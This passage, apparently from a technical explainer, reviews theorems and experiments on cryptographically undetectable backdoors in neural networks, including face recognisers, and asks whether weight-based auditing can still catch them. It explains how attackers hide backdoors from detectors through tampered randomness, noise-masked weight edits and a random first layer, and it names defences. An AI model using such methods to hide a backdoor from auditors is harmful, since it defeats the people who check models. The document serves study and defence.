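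- In the second, the hidden layer sets negative values to zero. The theorem assumes that sparse PCA is hard. This is the problem of distinguishing pure random noise from noise that varies slightly more along one hidden direction, where that direction involves only a few coordinates.

In both cases the attacker runs the unmodified training algorithm on unmodified data and tampers only with the random numbers. A client who checked the code and the data, but not where the random numbers came from, would find nothing wrong.

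These theorems also cover spectral tests like the one Tran and colleagues designed. In the cosine network, the hidden weights form evenly spaced bands along the direction of the key, but their variance in that direction is about the same as in a model without a backdoor. Singular values measure only how much the weights vary, so they don't reveal the bands.

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the cosine version with two ordinary Python libraries. Their main experiment used inputs of 64 numbers, a key that changed 10 of them, and 1,200 random features. The backdoored model was right on 68.8% of inputs and a clean one on 68.4%. Adding the key changed the prediction for 86.9% of inputs, while a random fake key changed it for 48.9%, about the rate expected by chance. With a different parameter setting,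 the real key worked 99.8% of the time. Six statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the outputs, showed no significant difference between backdoored and clean models.

The experiment shows that the attack is easy to build, but it is much weaker evidence that the attack is hard to detect. The theorem describes what happens as models grow, and Collins and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their sizes for convenience, with no proof that the lattice problem is hard at those sizes. In their tests, they did not choose inputs based on the model's earlier answers or search for a direction along which the weights form bands.

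Goldwasser and colleagues also point out a risk for the attacker. Using the backdoor means adding the same key to many inputs, which an operator who keeps a log might notice. They add that anyone who sees one input before and after the change can activate the backdoor on any other input.

### Deep networks with a random first layer

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the full-access result to deep networks and ruled out all tests, not just efficient ones. Their theorem applies to networks that meet three conditions:

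- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of independent, normally distributed random numbers. It has far fewer outputs than inputs, and training never changes it.
- The remaining layers, taken together, neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The attacker has to control how the first layer is generated. The data and the rest of the training can be completely honest.

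The attacker's key is a pattern of +1s and −1s, one for each number in the input. The first layer maps this pattern almost to zero, so adding it to any input barely changes the output. Bogdanov and colleagues call two inputs with nearly the same output a colliding pair. They prove that if lattice problems are hard, nobody without the key can efficiently find even one pair whose outputs are as close as those the key produces.

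If the first layer has *n* inputs and *m* outputs, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. This part of the theorem doesn't assume that any computational problem is hard, so it applies even to an auditor who sees every weight and has unlimited computing power.

Even if an auditor tried every pattern until one worked, that would not show that the model was backdoored, because honest models have such patterns too. There are 2ⁿ possible patterns, and a random first layer that compresses its input enough will almost certainly map some of them close to zero. The main difference between the two kinds of model is that someone knows a pattern for the backdoored one.

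The distance is not exactly zero, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe a simple test that comes close to the theoretical limit. The auditor adds up the squares of all the first-layer weights. The expected total is *mn* in an honest model and about *m* lower in a backdoored one. The table estimates how well this test works at a 5% false positive rate. It also shows the strength the theorem guarantees, which is how many times more closely the attacker's pairs collide than anyone else's. Both columns are calculated from the paper's formulas without its unspecified constants, and the strength does not account for any loss in the later layers.

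| Inputs *n* | Outputs *m* | Backdoored models flagged | Guaranteed strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 256 | 10.7% | 0.02 |
| 76,800 (one FaceNet photo) | 512 | 5.6% | 2 × 10⁴¹ |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 5.2% | 3 × 10²⁹⁶ |

A strength below 1 means the theorem guarantees the attacker no advantage. The first row gives the dimensions of the network in the researchers' own demonstration, which computes embeddings of small grey pictures of clothing. When they added a scaled-up pattern to a picture of an ankle boot, the embedding stayed much closer to that of the original picture than the embedding of another ankle boot did. So the mechanism works, but the theorem gives very little protection at that size.

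Depth also weakens the guarantee. The demonstration network multiplies negative values by 0.01 after each layer, a common default, and each of these steps can divide the guaranteed strength by 100. With an input the size of a FaceNet photo, the guarantee would run out after about 20 layers. The real strength may be much higher than the guarantee. In tests on a single layer with 100 inputs, the secret pattern came hundreds of millions of times closer to zero than the best pattern that three other search methods found. But Bogdanov and colleagues note that backdoors this strong are no longer statistically undetectable. They think efficient tests may still fail to find them, but do not prove this.

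### Pretrained classifiers

Most published models have a trained first layer, so that theorem doesn't cover them. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) claim a guarantee of undetectability for ordinary pretrained image classifiers. Their attacker edits the fully connected layers at the end of a finished model, adding a weak signal along a few coordinates and random noise to hide it. Adding a faint pattern to an image then makes the model assign the image to the attacker's chosen class. If sparse PCA is computationally hard, no efficient test can distinguish this model from a clean reference, even with access to all the weights.

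The strength of the undetectability claim depends on what counts as a clean model. The reference is the same classifier with the noise but without the signal. Choudhary and colleagues prove that this reference gives the same answers as the original classifier on nearly all inputs if the original usually decides by a clear margin. They argue that any sound detector must classify the reference as clean, because it behaves like a clean model, and must therefore classify the backdoored model as clean too.

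Honest developers rarely add random noise to a finished classifier's weights, so a detector that flagged every model with such noise might cause few false alarms in practice. An auditor who has the original model could subtract its weights and see the noise. The theorem implies that the auditor could not then efficiently determine whether the noise hides a signal, but the auditor could still reject the model because nobody can explain the change.

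The experiments also suggest that the theorem doesn't yet describe networks of the size tested. For the ResNet-18 architecture, the original and reference models both scored 86.8% on CIFAR-10, while the backdoored models averaged 78.3%. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, and the theorem rules out a reliable difference in accuracy only for sufficiently large layers. Choudhary and colleagues describe the loss as moderate and don't conclude that the theorem fails to describe these networks. For a vision transformer, the loss was only 0.2 points, so measuring accuracy would do little to detect the backdoor. Three published detectors did poorly overall, and the rates at which they flagged backdoored and reference models differed by an average of 12 percentage points.

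### Why a colliding pair is not a merge

In both colliding pairs and merged classes, inputs that should be far apart get nearly the same embedding. But the second image of a colliding pair is the first plus a noise-like pattern, so both show the same person, and a recogniser that matches them has made no mistake. To merge person A with person B this way, the attacker would need photos of B that equal photos of A plus a multiple of the pattern, and natural photos don't differ like that. The attacker also needs nearly exact control of the pixel values, which is possible in an uploaded file but hardly possible for a face in front of a camera.

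FaceNet also does not meet the theorem's conditions. It learns its first layer, and its last linear layer reduces 1,792 numbers to 512, so some quite different inputs to that layer produce the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues mention Weight Surgery as related work and note that it has no rigorous guarantee against detection in general.

A more basic difference is that a class-based backdoor acts on ordinary photographs. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the inputs that trigger an undetectable backdoor must make up a vanishingly small share of the data the model is meant for. Photos of a person whose class the backdoor shatters may be rare, but anyone who knows the person can take them.

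A simple test limits what any future theorem could prove. Suppose an auditor embeds two photos of the target and flags the model if they don't match. In the main FaceNet experiment of Zehavi and colleagues, this test would flag 97.4% of the models in which the target is shattered. It would flag at most about 1.3% of clean models, even if all the clean model's benchmark errors were on matched pairs. The total variation distance between clean and backdoored models, for a known target, is therefore at least about 0.96. An attacker can reduce it only by letting more of the target's photos match, which is what shattering is meant to prevent. For merging, the same argument gives a distance of at least 0.93.

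The attacker's only secret is then whom the backdoor affects, which is easy to guess by cryptographic standards. There are about 8 billion (2³³) people, while a typical cryptographic key is one of at least 2¹²⁸ possibilities. An auditor with photos of everyone could check each person for shattering. Auditors have enough computing power for this but lack the photos, and the chance that they have the target's may be small.

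Merging is harder to find this way. The world's population forms about 3 × 10¹⁹ pairs, and a clean model that wrongly matched one pair in a million would match 3 × 10¹³ of them. A planted merge would be hidden among these natural ones, much as the secret pattern of Bogdanov and colleagues is one of many that honestly trained models also have. An attacker willing to impersonate anyone could search a large collection for someone the model already matches with them, without changing the model. Comparing the two people's centroids could still reveal the match, but examining the weights could not, because nobody changed them.

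### Does geometric auditing survive?

Every check described so far is an efficient test. Where the theorems apply, no efficient test can detect the backdoor, including any combination of these checks and any test invented later. For the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues consider, more computing power doesn't help either. By contrast, attacks that suppress latent separability defeat particular clustering tests, and a better test might still detect them.

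The theorems also cover a growing range of models. In 2022 the full-access theorems covered networks with one hidden layer, and by 2026 they covered some deep networks and, if one accepts the noisy reference, pretrained classifiers. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a 2024 result by Kalavasis and others that covers some language models. It relies on obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that its workings can't be understood, and they consider it far from practical. If it became practical, an attacker could perhaps hide the rule that shatters a person in the same way. The rank test, the subtraction of a reference model and the comparison of layers might then all fail, which would leave an auditor who lacks the target's photos with nothing to examine.

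This is a convincing argument against any claim to have shown that a model has no backdoor of any kind. Even if an auditor measured photos of 10,000 people and found every cone normal, the model could still respond to a secret key.

But the operator of a face recognition system often only needs to know whether the model matches particular people with themselves and not with each other. The operator can check this by measuring the angles between the embeddings of their photos. No theorem rules out this check, because a backdoor that leaves those angles normal doesn't affect how the model matches those photos. The watchlist check described earlier therefore still works, as long as the photos resemble the ones the system will receive. An attacker could limit the backdoor to, say, infrared images of the target, and a check that used only ordinary photos would miss it.

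None of these theorems protects Weight Surgery from an examination of the weights either. The signal that Choudhary and colleagues hide must be weak compared with the surrounding noise, whereas Weight Surgery makes a large change in one direction. In the earlier rough calculation for a random matrix, the difference between the edited and clean matrices had a singular value of about 32. To match that, the attacker would have to add noise about 0.6 times the size of a typical weight. Nobody seems to have tested whether the recogniser or the backdoor would still work with that much noise.

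Goldwasser and colleagues recommend looking for defences that don't depend on detection. They prove that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs and that gradient descent never changes, so retraining is not a reliable defence. An operator can average a model's answers over noisy copies of each input, which cancels the effect of a small secret change to the input if the operator knows roughly how large the change is. This wouldn't help with a shattered person, because noisy copies of an ordinary photo still show that person. A client can also supply the random numbers for training and demand a proof that the developer used them. That would stop an attacker who tampers only with the randomness, and it would also stop Weight Surgery if the proof covered the final weights. But an organisation that downloads a finished model usually has no such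 proof and has to rely on measurements.
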